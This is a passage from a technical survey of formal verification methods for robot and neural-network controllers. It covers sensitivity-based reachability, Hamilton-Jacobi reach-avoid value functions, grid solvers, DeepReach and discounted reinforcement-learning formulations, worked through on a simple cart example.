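Simulation can estimate the constant but cannot prove an upper bound on it. The estimate is the largest ratio of final to initial distance among many simulated pairs of runs. It can never exceed the true constant, so any error is on the unsafe side. With the saturating policy, for example, pairs of starts below 1 all give a ratio of 0.135, but the true constant on [0.8, 1.2] is 0.165.

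Still, the objection applies to only some of these methods. Matrix measures, interval bounds on the sensitivity matrix and the optimisation in Lip-Verify derive their bounds from the equations or the network's weights. These methods simulate individual runs and use the bound to cover all the runs in between.

It does apply to DryVR. *DRYVR* (2017) treats a vehicle as a set of modes with a black-box simulator, and learns a separate discrepancy function for each mode from simulated runs. It assumes an exponential form, in which the distance between two runs is at most Ke^(γt) times their initial distance. Taking logarithms gives

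log(distance ratio) ≤ log K + γt.

Each pair of runs gives one point per sampled time, and the learning problem is to find a line above all the points. Without a disturbance, the cart's points lie on the line −t, so K = 1 and γ = −1.

The soundness proof in *DRYVR* assumes a correct discrepancy function. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) reports that a few dozen runs are enough to learn functions with nearly 100 percent correctness on typical automotive models. This is good evidence for vehicles with smooth, well-behaved dynamics, but weaker evidence for a neural policy, which can have a steep section that few random pairs straddle. Such a tool offers a probabilistic guarantee, which may be the most anyone can get without access to the equations.

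### Sensitivity as a guide to refinement

An estimated sensitivity can also be useful where its errors don't matter. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) uses it to decide where a set-propagation tool should refine its abstraction.

Their tool encloses each neuron's activation function with a polynomial and an error bound, starting with straight lines. If the resulting set is too large to prove the property, the tool raises the degree of some polynomials and tries again, without splitting the set. Raising all the degrees at once would be far too slow, so the tool uses backpropagation to compute how strongly each neuron affects the network's output, then multiplies this sensitivity by the neuron's current error bound to get a score. It raises the degree in the layer with the largest overall score.

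Ladner and Althoff evaluate the sensitivities at a single random point of the input set. The proof relies only on the enclosure, which is sound whatever the degrees are, so a misleading sensitivity only wastes time, even though a single sample would be useless as a bound. They also prove that, with unlimited refinement and no simplification of the sets, the enclosure converges to the true output set, provided that the scores are proportional to the error bounds.

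The experiments compared six ways of choosing which neurons to refine, using random networks with 50 neurons in each intermediate layer. For networks with six or more layers, the product of sensitivity and error gave the tightest enclosure in 52 of 60 cases, and sensitivity alone never did. A neuron can have a large influence on the output and still need no refinement if its enclosure is already tight. On the smallest networks, with four layers, the product was the best choice in only one of ten cases.

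In the closed-loop test, a quadrotor had to settle in a goal region within five seconds. CORA with straight-line enclosures ran for 15 seconds without proving or disproving this property, because the sets grew uncontrollably after a few time steps. After one refinement of the first nonlinear layer, CORA proved the property in 296 seconds. POLAR took 1,533 seconds to prove it.

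## The case for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability: solving for every state that succeeds

Set propagation and sensitivity analysis start from a given initial set. If the cart might also start at 1.4 or −2, you have to run them again. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the task instead. It computes a value function whose sign at each state indicates whether the task succeeds from there under the worst possible disturbance.

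Lygeros, Mitchell, Tomlin and colleagues developed the basic theory for "reach" and "avoid" problems in the early 2000s, drawing on the older theory of differential games. Margellos and Lygeros, and later Fisac and colleagues, extended it to reach-avoid tasks. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a 2017 tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues, gives the main arguments for the approach: it works for general nonlinear dynamics, handles controls and disturbances easily, and can represent sets of any shape. However, the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

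### Scoring a run

The method needs two margin functions. The function l is zero or negative in the goal A and positive outside it. The function g is positive inside the forbidden region B, negative outside it, and zero at its edge, which we count as a failure. Both are usually signed distances, so for the cart l(x) = |x| − 0.3 and g(x) = x − 1.5. With several obstacles, g is the largest of their separate margins, so B can have any shape and any number of pieces.

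The score of a run that is in state x at time t is

J = min over τ in [t, T] of max{ l(ξ(τ)), max over s in [t, τ] of g(ξ(s)) }.

For a fixed arrival time τ, the outer maximum is negative only if the robot is inside A at τ and has stayed outside B up to then. Taking the minimum over τ then gives the value for the best arrival time. Apart from the sign, this is the STL robustness score of "avoid B until A".

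The value function V(x, t) is the score under the worst disturbance. If V is negative, the policy succeeds from x under any disturbance, and the size of V is the margin of success. Bansal and colleagues describe this as turning a "game of kind", which you either win or lose, into a "game of degree", which has a score. Many papers reverse the signs so that positive means success, including those by Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert discussed below.

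### Working back from the deadline

Computing V by trying every disturbance signal is impossible, but there is a recursion that avoids it. Take discrete time first. The best arrival time is either now or later. If it is now, the score is max{g(x), l(x)}. If it is later, the score is max{g(x), the score from the next state}, because the robot still has to be outside B now. The smaller of these two is

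V_k(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), V_(k+1)(next state) } },

where the worst disturbance makes V_(k+1)(next state) as large as possible. At the deadline only "now" is left, so V_N(x) = max{g(x), l(x)}.

Suppose the cart's controller updates every 0.1 seconds, so each step takes x to 0.9x and the disturbance adds at most 0.01 in either direction. At the deadline, the cart succeeds if |x| ≤ 0.3. One step earlier, it succeeds if 0.9|x| + 0.01 ≤ 0.3, which means |x| ≤ 0.322. The bound is 0.347 two steps before the deadline and 1.745 twenty steps before it. Region B excludes states from 1.5 upward, so the sampled cart succeeds from [−1.745, 1.5).

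For continuous time, shrink the step to dt. The value at the next state is then approximately V + dt(∂V/∂t + H), where

H = max over d in D of ∇V · f(x, π(x), d).

H is called the Hamiltonian. It is the fastest rate at which the disturbance can increase V by moving the state. Put this into the recursion and subtract V from both sides. The factor dt is positive and doesn't affect which terms are zero, so it drops out, leaving

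max{ g − V, min{ l − V, ∂V/∂t + H } } = 0, with V(x, T) = max{ g(x), l(x) }.

Without l and g, the equation ∂V/∂t + H = 0 would only describe where the robot is at time T. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* that, for the avoid problem, the extra term keeps track of what happened earlier in the run. The minimum with l preserves a success after the robot has left the goal, and the maximum with g does the same for a failure.

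This also solves the arrival-time problem without dropping runs as they arrive. For the narrow goal [0.48, 0.52], the recursion gives [0.48, 1.5) as the set of good starts, which contains X₀ = [0.8, 1.2].

### The cart's value function

With the original goal and the continuous policy, the Hamiltonian is −x ∂V/∂x + 0.1|∂V/∂x|. The solution at time 0 has three pieces:

- V = |x| − 0.3 for |x| ≤ 0.1;
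- V = 0.135(|x| − 0.1) − 0.2 for x between 0.1 and about 1.488, and for all x below −0.1;
- V = x − 1.5 for x above 1.488.

Each piece makes a different term of the equation zero. Close to the centre of the goal, the cart scores best immediately, so V = l. Close to B, the cart's score is limited by how near to B it starts, so V = g. Everywhere else, the cart scores best at the deadline, so V = (|x| − 0.1)e^(−(2−t)) − 0.2. For positive x, the time derivative is then (x − 0.1)e^(−(2−t)) and H is its negative, so the two sum to zero.

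V is zero at x = −1.578 and at x = 1.5, so the cart succeeds from about [−1.578, 1.5), which matches the exact formula for its motion. The highest value of V on X₀ is −0.051, at x = 1.2, which proves that the cart succeeds from every state in X₀ with a margin of 5 centimetres.

This V has kinks, for example at 0 and 1.488, where ∂V/∂x doesn't exist, so the equation needs a weaker notion of solution. A viscosity solution is a continuous function that satisfies the equation as an inequality wherever a smooth function touches it from above or below, with the smooth function's derivatives in place of its own. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) proves that the value function is the only viscosity solution of a slightly more general version of this equation. The proof requires only continuous margin functions,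 bounded inputs, and dynamics that are continuous, are locally Lipschitz in the state and grow at most linearly. A ReLU policy meets the Lipschitz condition, but a policy that jumps from one input to another does not.

### A winnable state is not a verified policy

Much of the literature doesn't fix a policy. It asks whether any controller could succeed, which makes the problem a game between one player who chooses u and another who chooses d. For a reach-avoid task with the signs used here, the Hamiltonian becomes

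H = min over u of max over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

The game must also specify what each player knows. The standard rule gives the disturbance a "non-anticipative" strategy, which may depend on the control signal up to the present but not on its future. Bansal and colleagues point out that this gives the disturbance an advantage, because it can react instantly to the current input. Real wind doesn't react to a controller, but a guarantee has to cover every possible wind, including the one that happens to be worst for whatever the controller does. With a fixed policy, the disturbance is the only player, and V solves an ordinary optimisation problem over disturbances.

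The cart can now use any force with |u| ≤ 2, so x' = u + d. When the controller pushes towards zero with full force and the worst disturbance pushes the other way, the cart moves at 1.9 metres per second and covers 3.8 metres in two seconds. It can therefore reach the goal from as far left as −4.1. On the right, B again limits it to starts below 1.5.

| Start | V, fixed policy −x | V, free controller with force up to 2 |
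|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.057 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.105 | −0.3 |
| 1.2 | −0.051 | −0.3 |
| 1.4 | −0.024 | −0.1 |
| 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

From −2, the policy −x never commands a force greater than 2, so it obeys the same limit as the free controller. It still fails under a steady push of −0.1 because its force shrinks as the cart approaches zero. Someone who computed [−4.1, 1.5) and then trained a network to drive the cart would know only that the task is possible from −2, and would still have to verify the network.

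The free-controller set can also show that a task is impossible. No controller with |u| ≤ 2 can guarantee success from −4.5, so there's no point in training one for that start. The value function also supplies a controller, which at each moment applies the u that attains the minimum in H. For the cart, this means full force towards zero. But computing this u requires the true state, which a robot has to estimate from sensors.

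### Staying out of B after reaching A

The value function above encodes "avoid B until A". A robot that reaches A and then crashes still gets a good score, because the minimum is set at the moment of arrival and nothing afterwards affects it. To satisfy "reach A and never enter B", the controller must bring the robot to A in a state from which it can still avoid B.

This suggests solving two problems in sequence. First solve the avoid problem alone, which gives V_avoid(x, t), the worst value of g that the best controller has to accept between t and T. Then replace the goal's margin l with

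l̃(x, t) = max{ l(x), V_avoid(x, t) },

and solve the usual reach-avoid problem with l̃ in place of l. The new goal is the part of A from which the robot can avoid B until the horizon.

A heavier cart shows which states the new goal excludes. Suppose its state is a position p and a velocity v, the controller can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s², and there is no disturbance. Braking from speed v takes v²/2 metres. A cart at p = 0.3 that is moving right faster than about 1.55 m/s can't stop before p = 1.5, so the new goal excludes that state if there is enough time left for the cart to crash before the deadline T. Near the deadline there isn't enough time, so a cart that races into A at the last moment counts as a success even though it will crash just after T. A robot that keeps running after T needs either a longer horizon for the avoid problem or an invariant set to finish in.

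Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, call this task "reach-always-avoid" and prove the two-stage construction for discrete time without an adversary. They also show that an optimal controller may need memory. In their example, a robot can reach its target only by crossing a mildly hazardous spot marked by a cone. It should cross if it hasn't yet been to the target and stay away from the cone otherwise, but its current position doesn't show which case applies. They therefore add the best goal score and the worst obstacle score so far to the state, and prove that no further information about the past would help.

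An adversary makes the proof harder, because the value function for a combined task isn't in general a simple combination of the separate value functions. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) prove in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* that the construction still works in continuous time over a finite horizon. They apply it to drug dosing, where a patient's total exposure to a drug in the blood has to reach a therapeutic threshold while the concentration in the kidneys stays below a toxic one. A controller that solves the plain reach-avoid problem doses fast and reaches the therapeutic threshold, but the drug then moves from the blood to the kidneys and becomes toxic there. Stopping the dose at the threshold doesn't prevent this, because of the drug already in the blood, which plays the same role as the heavier cart's momentum. The two-stage controller meets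 both requirements in their simulation.

For a fixed policy, two separate computations are enough. Only the disturbance is left to optimise, so the worst score for "reach and never enter" is the larger of the worst score for "reach" and the worst score for "avoid". This doesn't work for a free controller. If B lay between the cart and its goal, the controller could reach the goal or avoid B, but not both.

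### Obligations with an "or"

Fixing the policy makes "and" easy, but not "or". Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues give an example in their paper on unifying the fundamental tasks. A point moves with x' = u + d, where u lies between 0 and 1 and d between −1 and 1. It starts at −2 and has four seconds either to visit the interval (−1, 1) or to finish below 1. Holding the disturbance at d = −1 keeps the point out of the interval. Holding it at d = 1 makes the point finish above 1, but the point passes through the interval on the way. The disturbance can therefore prevent either option on its own, but every run satisfies at least one of them.

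Computing a value function for each option and taking the better one would therefore fail to verify a property that holds. Hirsch and colleagues instead treat "reach the target, or be in a given set at the final time T, without leaving the permitted region beforehand" as a single task. Its value function satisfies the same equation as the one for reach-avoid, with a different condition at T.

This also suggests a way to check the clauses □p ∨ ◇q that make up obligation properties. A run violates such a clause exactly when p is false at some time and q is never true. Causing a violation is therefore a reach-always-avoid task for the disturbance, with "not p" as the goal and q as the obstacle. For a fixed policy, a verifier can run the two-stage construction with the disturbance as the controller. The clause holds from every state where no disturbance can cause a violation.

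The earlier clause required the cart to stay above 0.35 for the first second or to drop below 0.2 by time 2. To violate it, the disturbance has to bring the cart to 0.35 or lower within the first second and keep it at 0.2 or higher until time 2. From time t, it can keep the cart at 0.2 or higher until time 2 only if x ≥ 0.1 + 0.1e^(2−t). This threshold is 0.372 at time 1 and higher before then, so a cart at 0.35 or lower during the first second can't meet it. The clause therefore holds from every position on the rail, whereas the forward proof with an automaton established it only for starts in [0.8, 1.2].

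### Solving the equation on a grid

For most robots, V has no known closed form, so a solver approximates it at the points of a grid over the state space, starting with max{g, l} at time T. At each point, the solver estimates ∇V from neighbouring points, computes H, takes a small step back in time, and then applies the minimum with l and the maximum with g. The good states are those where V is negative. This approach, called the level-set method, can follow sets that bend, split or merge because it stores V rather than an explicit description of the set.

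Several of these solvers are built on Mitchell's Level Set Toolbox for MATLAB. Bansal and colleagues describe helperOC, which adds tools for optimal control, and BEACLS, a C++ version that runs on graphics processors. In helperOC the user works out the optimal inputs by hand, which is often easy. For a car that moves at constant speed and controls only its turning rate, H contains the turning rate multiplied by the derivative of V with respect to heading, so the best choice is always one of the two extreme turning rates.

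The grid's main weakness for proof is that its error can make the computed set either too large or too small. Herbert and colleagues call a solution "exact" if it is numerically convergent, meaning that it approaches the true solution as the grid gets finer. This is weaker than the soundness of an over-approximation, which holds for every step size.

In the cart example, a solver that gets every slope exactly right but steps back through time with Euler's method, 0.1 seconds at a time, puts the left edge of the good set at −1.745. The true edge is −1.578. The error is the same as for the sampled controller because the arithmetic is the same. The computed set would include a start at −1.65, from which a steady push of −0.1 leaves the cart at −0.310, outside the goal. Steps of 0.01 seconds move the edge to −1.593, which is much closer but still on the unsafe side.

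In practice, it helps to accept only states whose V is well below zero. The coarse solver gives V = −0.066 at x = 1.2, where the true value is −0.051, and this error of 0.015 is too small to change the conclusion about X₀. A user who doesn't know the true value can compare results from two grids, which gives evidence about the error but doesn't bound it. For a proof, the user could take the set computed on the grid and check it with a sound forward method.

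### Verifying policies that misjudge the state

A robot that navigates by camera acts on an estimate of its state. This is a problem for the two-player game, in which the controller sees the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid it by fixing the controller. They combine the sensors, the estimator and the controller into one closed loop,

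x' = f(x, π(x + e), d),

where e is a bounded estimation error. An adversary chooses both e and d, and the standard equation applies. Their study covers only "avoid".

For the cart, a position error of at most 0.05 metres changes the force by at most 0.05, which is like raising the disturbance limit from 0.1 to 0.15. The set of good starts for the reach-avoid task shrinks from [−1.578, 1.5) to about [−1.258, 1.258], which still contains X₀. The proof for X₀ holds for errors of up to about 0.059 metres.

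The difficult part is the Hamiltonian, which now requires finding the worst error for a neural network at every grid point. If the controller is simple enough, Lin and colleagues do this exactly. Otherwise they use α,β-CROWN to compute a box that contains every control input the network could produce at that point, and let the adversary choose any value in the box. This is sound, apart from grid error. It also loses less precision than passing a range of inputs to a set-propagation tool, because the true state at each grid point is known, so the box has to cover only the estimation error rather than a whole set of states.

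Their first test is a taxiing aircraft that moves at 5 m/s and has to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula steers using these estimates. They took error bounds from tests in a flight simulator and computed value functions over 20 seconds on a grid with 101 points for each of three state variables. Each value function took at most two seconds to compute on a graphics processor. The aircraft's starting state is provably safe for error bounds that cover up to 99.68 percent of the observed errors. At 99.7 percent the controller fails, but they used the value function to find other controller settings that remain safe at that level. The guarantee doesn't cover errors outside the bounds, which occurred in the test data.

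Their other test uses a rover that drives at 1 m/s in the lunar night. With its headlights off, its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second along each axis. They verified a planning controller and a neural network trained to imitate it. The network's unsafe set was consistently larger, partly because it imitates the controller imperfectly and partly because the CROWN bounds are loose. Bounding the network over the grid took about 30 minutes, and solving for the value function took about 20 seconds. They also ran 10,000 random simulations of the planning controller from each grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states for which the value function produced actual collisions, even though the estimates had settled after 1,000 samples. They then used the value function to find how long the rover can safely drive before it has to switch its headlights on.

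Lin and colleagues also compared their method with the set-propagation tool NNV 2.0 on a simpler rover task with one obstacle and a small ReLU network. Both methods computed a set of potentially unsafe starting states, so a smaller volume is better.

| Horizon | Volume from NNV 2.0 (m²·rad) | Volume from Lin and colleagues (m²·rad) | NNV's volume as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 51 | 27 | 1.9 |
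| 1 s | 95 | 40 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 s | 162 | 58 | 2.8 |
| 2 s | 261 | 83 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 s | 365 | 115 | 3.2 |

NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores for all the horizons. The Hamilton-Jacobi computation, including the network bounds, took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability clearly won this comparison, but the setup favoured it. NNV had to compute a backward set by running time in reverse from the obstacle, whereas set-propagation tools usually follow a small initial set forward. It also put a box around the set at every step, which is a standard cause of the wrapping effect. Without those boxes, NNV's set was 2.04 times as large at one second, and the computation became intractable soon after. The comparison did not include tools that preserve more of the dependence between state and input, such as POLAR-Express. A fixed grid avoids the wrapping effect,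 but numerical error can still build up over the steps, as it did for the cart's left edge, contrary to Lin and colleagues' claim that a fixed grid avoids compounding error entirely.

### Replies to the dimension objection

Each extra state variable multiplies the number of grid points, which is the standard objection to using grids. The main response is decomposition, which splits a robot's equations into smaller systems and solves each on its own grid. Bansal and colleagues report that decomposition is exact for a class of nonlinear systems, even when the smaller systems share some states, controls or disturbances. It has produced reachable sets for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables, orders of magnitude faster than before.

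Suppose a robot moves in a plane, each coordinate follows the cart's equation with its own disturbance, and B is the region where x ≥ 1.5 or y ≥ 1.5. The robot avoids B exactly when both coordinates stay below 1.5, so splitting the problem into two one-dimensional ones loses nothing for "avoid". For "reach", both coordinates must be in [−0.3, 0.3] at the same time, and the separate solutions show only that each gets there at some time. That is enough for this robot, because neither coordinate leaves the interval after entering it.

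Decomposition helps less with a neural policy. It depends on the robot's physics having loosely connected parts. A free controller leaves those connections unchanged, but a network that reads all ten state variables to set every motor ties the parts together. One could still split the system by treating the missing variables as disturbances, a technique that Bansal and colleagues describe for systems that don't split exactly. The analysis would still not count a failing state as successful, but it would be more pessimistic because the disturbances can include values that those variables would never take on the real robot.

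Other methods avoid part of the computation. For linear systems, a generalised Hopf formula computes the value at a single state by solving an optimisation problem, without a grid. Herbert and colleagues start from an old solution when the robot's mass or the disturbance limits change. They prove that, for avoiding a region forever, any initial guess gives an unsafe set that is either correct or too large. In their examples, including a quadcopter with ten state variables, reusing the old solution was 1.6 times faster than starting afresh.

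Grid solvers are still a bottleneck. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) develops five methods for robot navigation, and the grid solver restricts four of them to low-dimensional models. The fifth replaces it with a search over sequences of extreme control inputs. The search can be limited to extreme inputs when the controls enter the equations linearly and their limits form a polytope, because one of the polytope's corners then always attains the best value of the Hamiltonian. This method handles systems with up to 13 state variables, but the values it produces for training a neural network are only approximate.

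## Hamilton-Jacobi value functions learned by neural networks

A neural network can replace the grid, taking a state and a time as inputs and returning an estimate of V. There are two main ways to train it. The first uses the Hamilton-Jacobi equation as the training signal and requires the robot's equations of motion. The second, reinforcement learning, requires only observed steps from a simulator or a real robot.

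### DeepReach: training on the equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, draw random states and times and measure how badly the network's function V_θ violates the equation there (θ stands for the network's weights). For a reach-avoid task the violation, called the residual, is

R(x, t) = max{ g − V_θ, min{ l − V_θ, ∂V_θ/∂t + H } }.

The true value function has a residual of zero. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average over all samples of

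|V_θ(x, T) − max{l, g}| + λ|R(x, t)|,

where the first term applies only to samples taken at the deadline T, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Automatic differentiation supplies the derivatives of V_θ. Nobody has to compute correct values of V in advance, except at the deadline, where they are simply max{l, g}.

The deadline term is essential because a wrong value function can still have zero residual. If we remove the forbidden region from the cart's task, a network that outputs −1 everywhere has zero derivatives, so H and the residual are zero at every state and time. But this output classifies every start as successful, including those too far away to reach the goal in two seconds.

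Correct values have to spread backward from the deadline T, so Bansal and Tomlin first train the network only at T, then slowly extend the window of sampled times back to 0. At each stage, the network fits slightly earlier times using the values it has already learned for later ones. They use sine activations because the residual contains derivatives of the network, and a ReLU network's derivatives are piecewise constant. With ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations, the mean squared error was about ten times as large.

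Bansal and Tomlin first tested their method on a chase between two vehicles, described by three relative coordinates, for which a nearly analytic solution exists. After 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, the learned unsafe set was wrong on 0.43 percent of the volume. Describing the same chase with six variables took 17 hours and gave similar accuracy. They take this as a sign that the computation needed depends on how complicated the value function is and much less on the number of variables. The comparison favours that conclusion, though, because the six-variable function is the three-variable one in different coordinates.

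In a nine-variable problem with two evaders and a pursuer, DeepReach found states from which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other. Analyzing each pair of vehicles separately misses these states. The only reach-avoid test had ten variables and two cars that must get past a stranded vehicle on a narrow road. Training took 25 hours. Bansal and Tomlin show example runs in which both cars get through, but give no success rate.

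### A small residual is not a proof

Bansal and Tomlin concede that the network inevitably makes prediction errors, which makes theoretical guarantees difficult. These errors can do more than slightly misplace the boundary of the reachable set.

If V_θ is exact at the deadline and its residual never exceeds ε at any state or time, its error is at most (1 + T)ε, or 3ε for the cart. We could then safely accept every state where V_θ is below −3ε. But training only measures the average residual over random samples, and a network with a tiny average residual can still be wrong in some thin region.

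For example, suppose V_θ is exact for the cart at the deadline but has an error in the last hundredth of a second that moves the left edge of the goal from −0.3 to −0.32. At all earlier times it satisfies the equation exactly. Averaged over positions from −2 to 2 and the full two seconds, the residual is below 0.0001, and only about one random sample in 20,000 lands where the network is wrong. But the earlier values all depend on the later ones, so the error spreads backward in time. Because the cart's policy pulls runs together over time, the 2-centimetre error grows 7.4-fold by time 0. The learned set of good starts then begins at about −1.73 instead of −1.578, and a cart that starts in the extra 15 centimetres can miss its goal.

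A learned set is only a candidate until it is confirmed by another method, such as a sound forward method or a correction based on sampled runs. The correction gives a statistical guarantee.

### Reinforcement learning and the discounted backup

Reinforcement learning improves its estimate of V by repeatedly replacing V(x) with a value computed from the next state, an operation called a backup. For a reach-avoid task without a deadline, the obvious backup is V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), V(next state) } }. If the policy isn't fixed, the next state is the one the best action leads to.

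This equation can have several solutions. Suppose the cart's goal is [0.4, 0.6] and the cart sits at 0 with no disturbance. It stays there forever and fails, so its true value is 0.4, its distance from the goal. But because its next state is also 0, the recursion is V(0) = max{ −1.5, min{ 0.4, V(0) } }. Any number from −1.5 to 0.4 satisfies this, including negative numbers, which would wrongly indicate success.

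Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem with a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) max{ l(x), g(x) } + γ max{ g(x), min{ l(x), V(next state) } }.

One can think of γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. With probability 1 − γ, the run stops immediately and its score is max{l, g}. For the cart at 0, the equation becomes V(0) = 0.4(1 − γ) + γV(0), and its only solution is the correct value, 0.4.

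The discount makes the backup a contraction, which brings any two estimates of V closer together. If two estimates differ by at most δ at every state, they still differ by at most δ after taking the minimum with l, the maximum with g or the best over all actions. The term max{l, g} is the same for both, so after one backup they differ by at most γδ. Repeated backups therefore converge to the same function from any initial guess. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes at most 44 backups when γ is 0.9 and at most 459 when it is 0.99.

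The discounted value is a conservative approximation of the original V. Stopping immediately can never give a lower value than having the option to continue, so mixing in max{l, g} never lowers the value. The set where the discounted value is negative therefore lies inside the true reach-avoid set. Hsu and colleagues prove that this subset grows with γ and approaches the true set as γ approaches 1, provided that the true set has an interior and V is not flat along its boundary.

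If the sampled cart keeps its original goal, disturbance and forbidden region but has no deadline, it succeeds from every start below 1.5. The discounted sets are as follows.

| γ | Starts with a negative discounted value |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.48 to 0.48 |
| 0.99 | −2.28 to 1.488 |
| 0.999 | −20.28 to 1.4988 |

With γ = 0.9, the set contains no point of X₀ = [0.8, 1.2], so γ has to end close to 1. But Hsu and colleagues found that starting training at 0.99 made convergence extremely slow. In some experiments, they started at 0.8 and raised γ in stages.

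Fisac and colleagues introduced this kind of discounting for the avoid problem in 2019. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives their backup as V = (1 − γ)g + γ max{ g, V(next state) }. Here the discount can make an unsafe policy look safe, because a robot that stops early avoids any later collision. Suppose a faulty policy moves the cart 0.1 metres to the right at every step, starting from 1.0. The cart enters B on the fifth step, but with γ = 0.8 its discounted value is −0.1, which counts as safe.

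### What the trained networks got wrong

The safe-side guarantee for reach-avoid holds for the exact solution of the discounted equation. Hsu and colleagues approximated that solution with deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action in each state. They simulated the resulting policies and compared the outcomes with the networks' predictions. A false success is a state from which the network predicts success but its policy fails.

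| Task | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that turns sharply | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns less sharply | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker evading a defender | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

In every task, false successes, the dangerous kind of error, had the higher rate, even though the exact solution would never produce them. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the network as an "untrusted oracle". They use it to choose actions, but simulate the policy from the current state before relying on it. For the car, this reduced false successes to zero because a state now counts as good only if the simulated run succeeds. The method still assumes that the simulator is accurate.

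One simulation is not enough when there is an opponent or a bounded disturbance, because either may behave differently from the simulation. In the attacker-defender game, Hsu and colleagues took starts from which the simulated attacker beat the learned defender, then tried 59,049 defence sequences against that attacker. For 33 percent of these starts, at least one sequence beat the attacker. In one case, the winning defence began with an odd turn that led to states the network had rarely seen in training.

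Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) note in their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that most of the methods they cover either model no disturbance or draw it at random. The survey lists results with up to 18 state variables for the avoid method of Fisac and colleagues, and with over 100 for later methods that include laser range readings in the state. These results show how far training scales, but many come from problems without the worst-case disturbance that makes a reachability proof valuable.

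### When the goal is next to the obstacle

*Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (Thorup, Castelletto et al., 2026) trains a value function for docking one satellite with another. The approaching satellite has to reach a small docking port with the right position, speed, orientation and rotation rate, without hitting the other satellite. DeepReach had worked mainly on avoid problems, and the group, which includes Bansal, found that it failed on this docking problem.

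V must be especially accurate when the goal is small and beside an obstacle. No run can score better than the deepest point of the goal, so if the goal is only 1 centimetre deep, every successful state has a value between −0.01 and 0. In DeepReach's three-variable test, the typical error against a grid solution was about 0.01. An error that large hardly matters for the cart, whose goal is 0.3 deep, but it could make V miss a narrow passage completely or show one that doesn't exist.

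Training is also harder. Thorup and colleagues explain that the nested minimum and maximum in the reach-avoid equation give the network almost no training signal over much of the state space. The set of good states also keeps growing as the horizon gets longer, whereas the unsafe set in an avoid problem typically stops changing after a short time. Errors made at short horizons therefore carry over into all the longer ones.

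Their first remedy is to build the deadline condition into the network's formula:

V_θ(x, t) = (T − t) φ_θ(x, t) + max{ l(x), g(x) },

where φ_θ is the trained part. At t = T the first term vanishes, so V_θ is exact whatever the weights are. This removes the deadline term from the loss, and with it the need for random samples to hit a tiny goal. It guarantees nothing at earlier times, and the cart's error in the last hundredth of a second could still occur.

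Thorup and colleagues also train the network on examples of V. From a given state, a planner simulates many variations of a control sequence, and the score of the best run becomes the training label. Their model has no disturbance, so the true value can't be worse than the score of an actual run. They add a penalty where the network predicts success but the planner found none. As the time horizon grows, training pauses at regular points and continues to longer horizons only once the network's values match the planner's closely enough on states it wasn't trained on.

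For a horizon of 10 seconds, training took about 12 hours for a planar model with six state variables and 28 hours for the full model with 13. Thorup and colleagues report that their method docked successfully more often than plain DeepReach, a short-horizon planner and the reinforcement learning method of Hsu and colleagues. In the planar case, the learned boundary closely matched a grid solution that combined separate solutions for position and rotation. Combining them is not exact for "reach" in general, but the error is probably small for a chaser that can hold still at the port.

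### Discounting without moving the boundary

Hsu and colleagues' discount changes which states have a negative value, so they have to raise γ towards 1. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, avoid this by discounting only the future value:

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), γV(next state) } }.

This multiplies the margins at step k by γ^k, which is positive and so doesn't change their signs. The states with a negative value are therefore exactly the reach-avoid set, for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. The backup is still a contraction, for the same reason as before.

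The disadvantage is that late successes are hard to tell apart from failures. A robot that stays safe but never arrives has a value of exactly 0. For the cart resting outside its goal, for example, V(0) = γV(0), and the only solution is V(0) = 0. If a run arrives after 50 steps and γ is 0.9, discounting shrinks its margin inside the goal to about half a percent of its original size. A small network error could easily reverse the sign of such a small value, so in practice γ can't be too low here either.

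The new value function is also smoother. Li and colleagues give an example with x_(k+1) = x_k + 0.01(x_k + u + d), where the controller has |u| ≤ 1, the disturbance has |d| ≤ 0.5, and the goal is x < −1. The controller can overcome the drift and the worst disturbance only when x < 0.5. The undiscounted value jumps at x = 0.5, and a network with continuous output can't reproduce the jump. Li and colleagues prove that their value is Lipschitz continuous if γ times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is less than 1, which in this example means γ below about 0.990. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves a similar result in continuous time.

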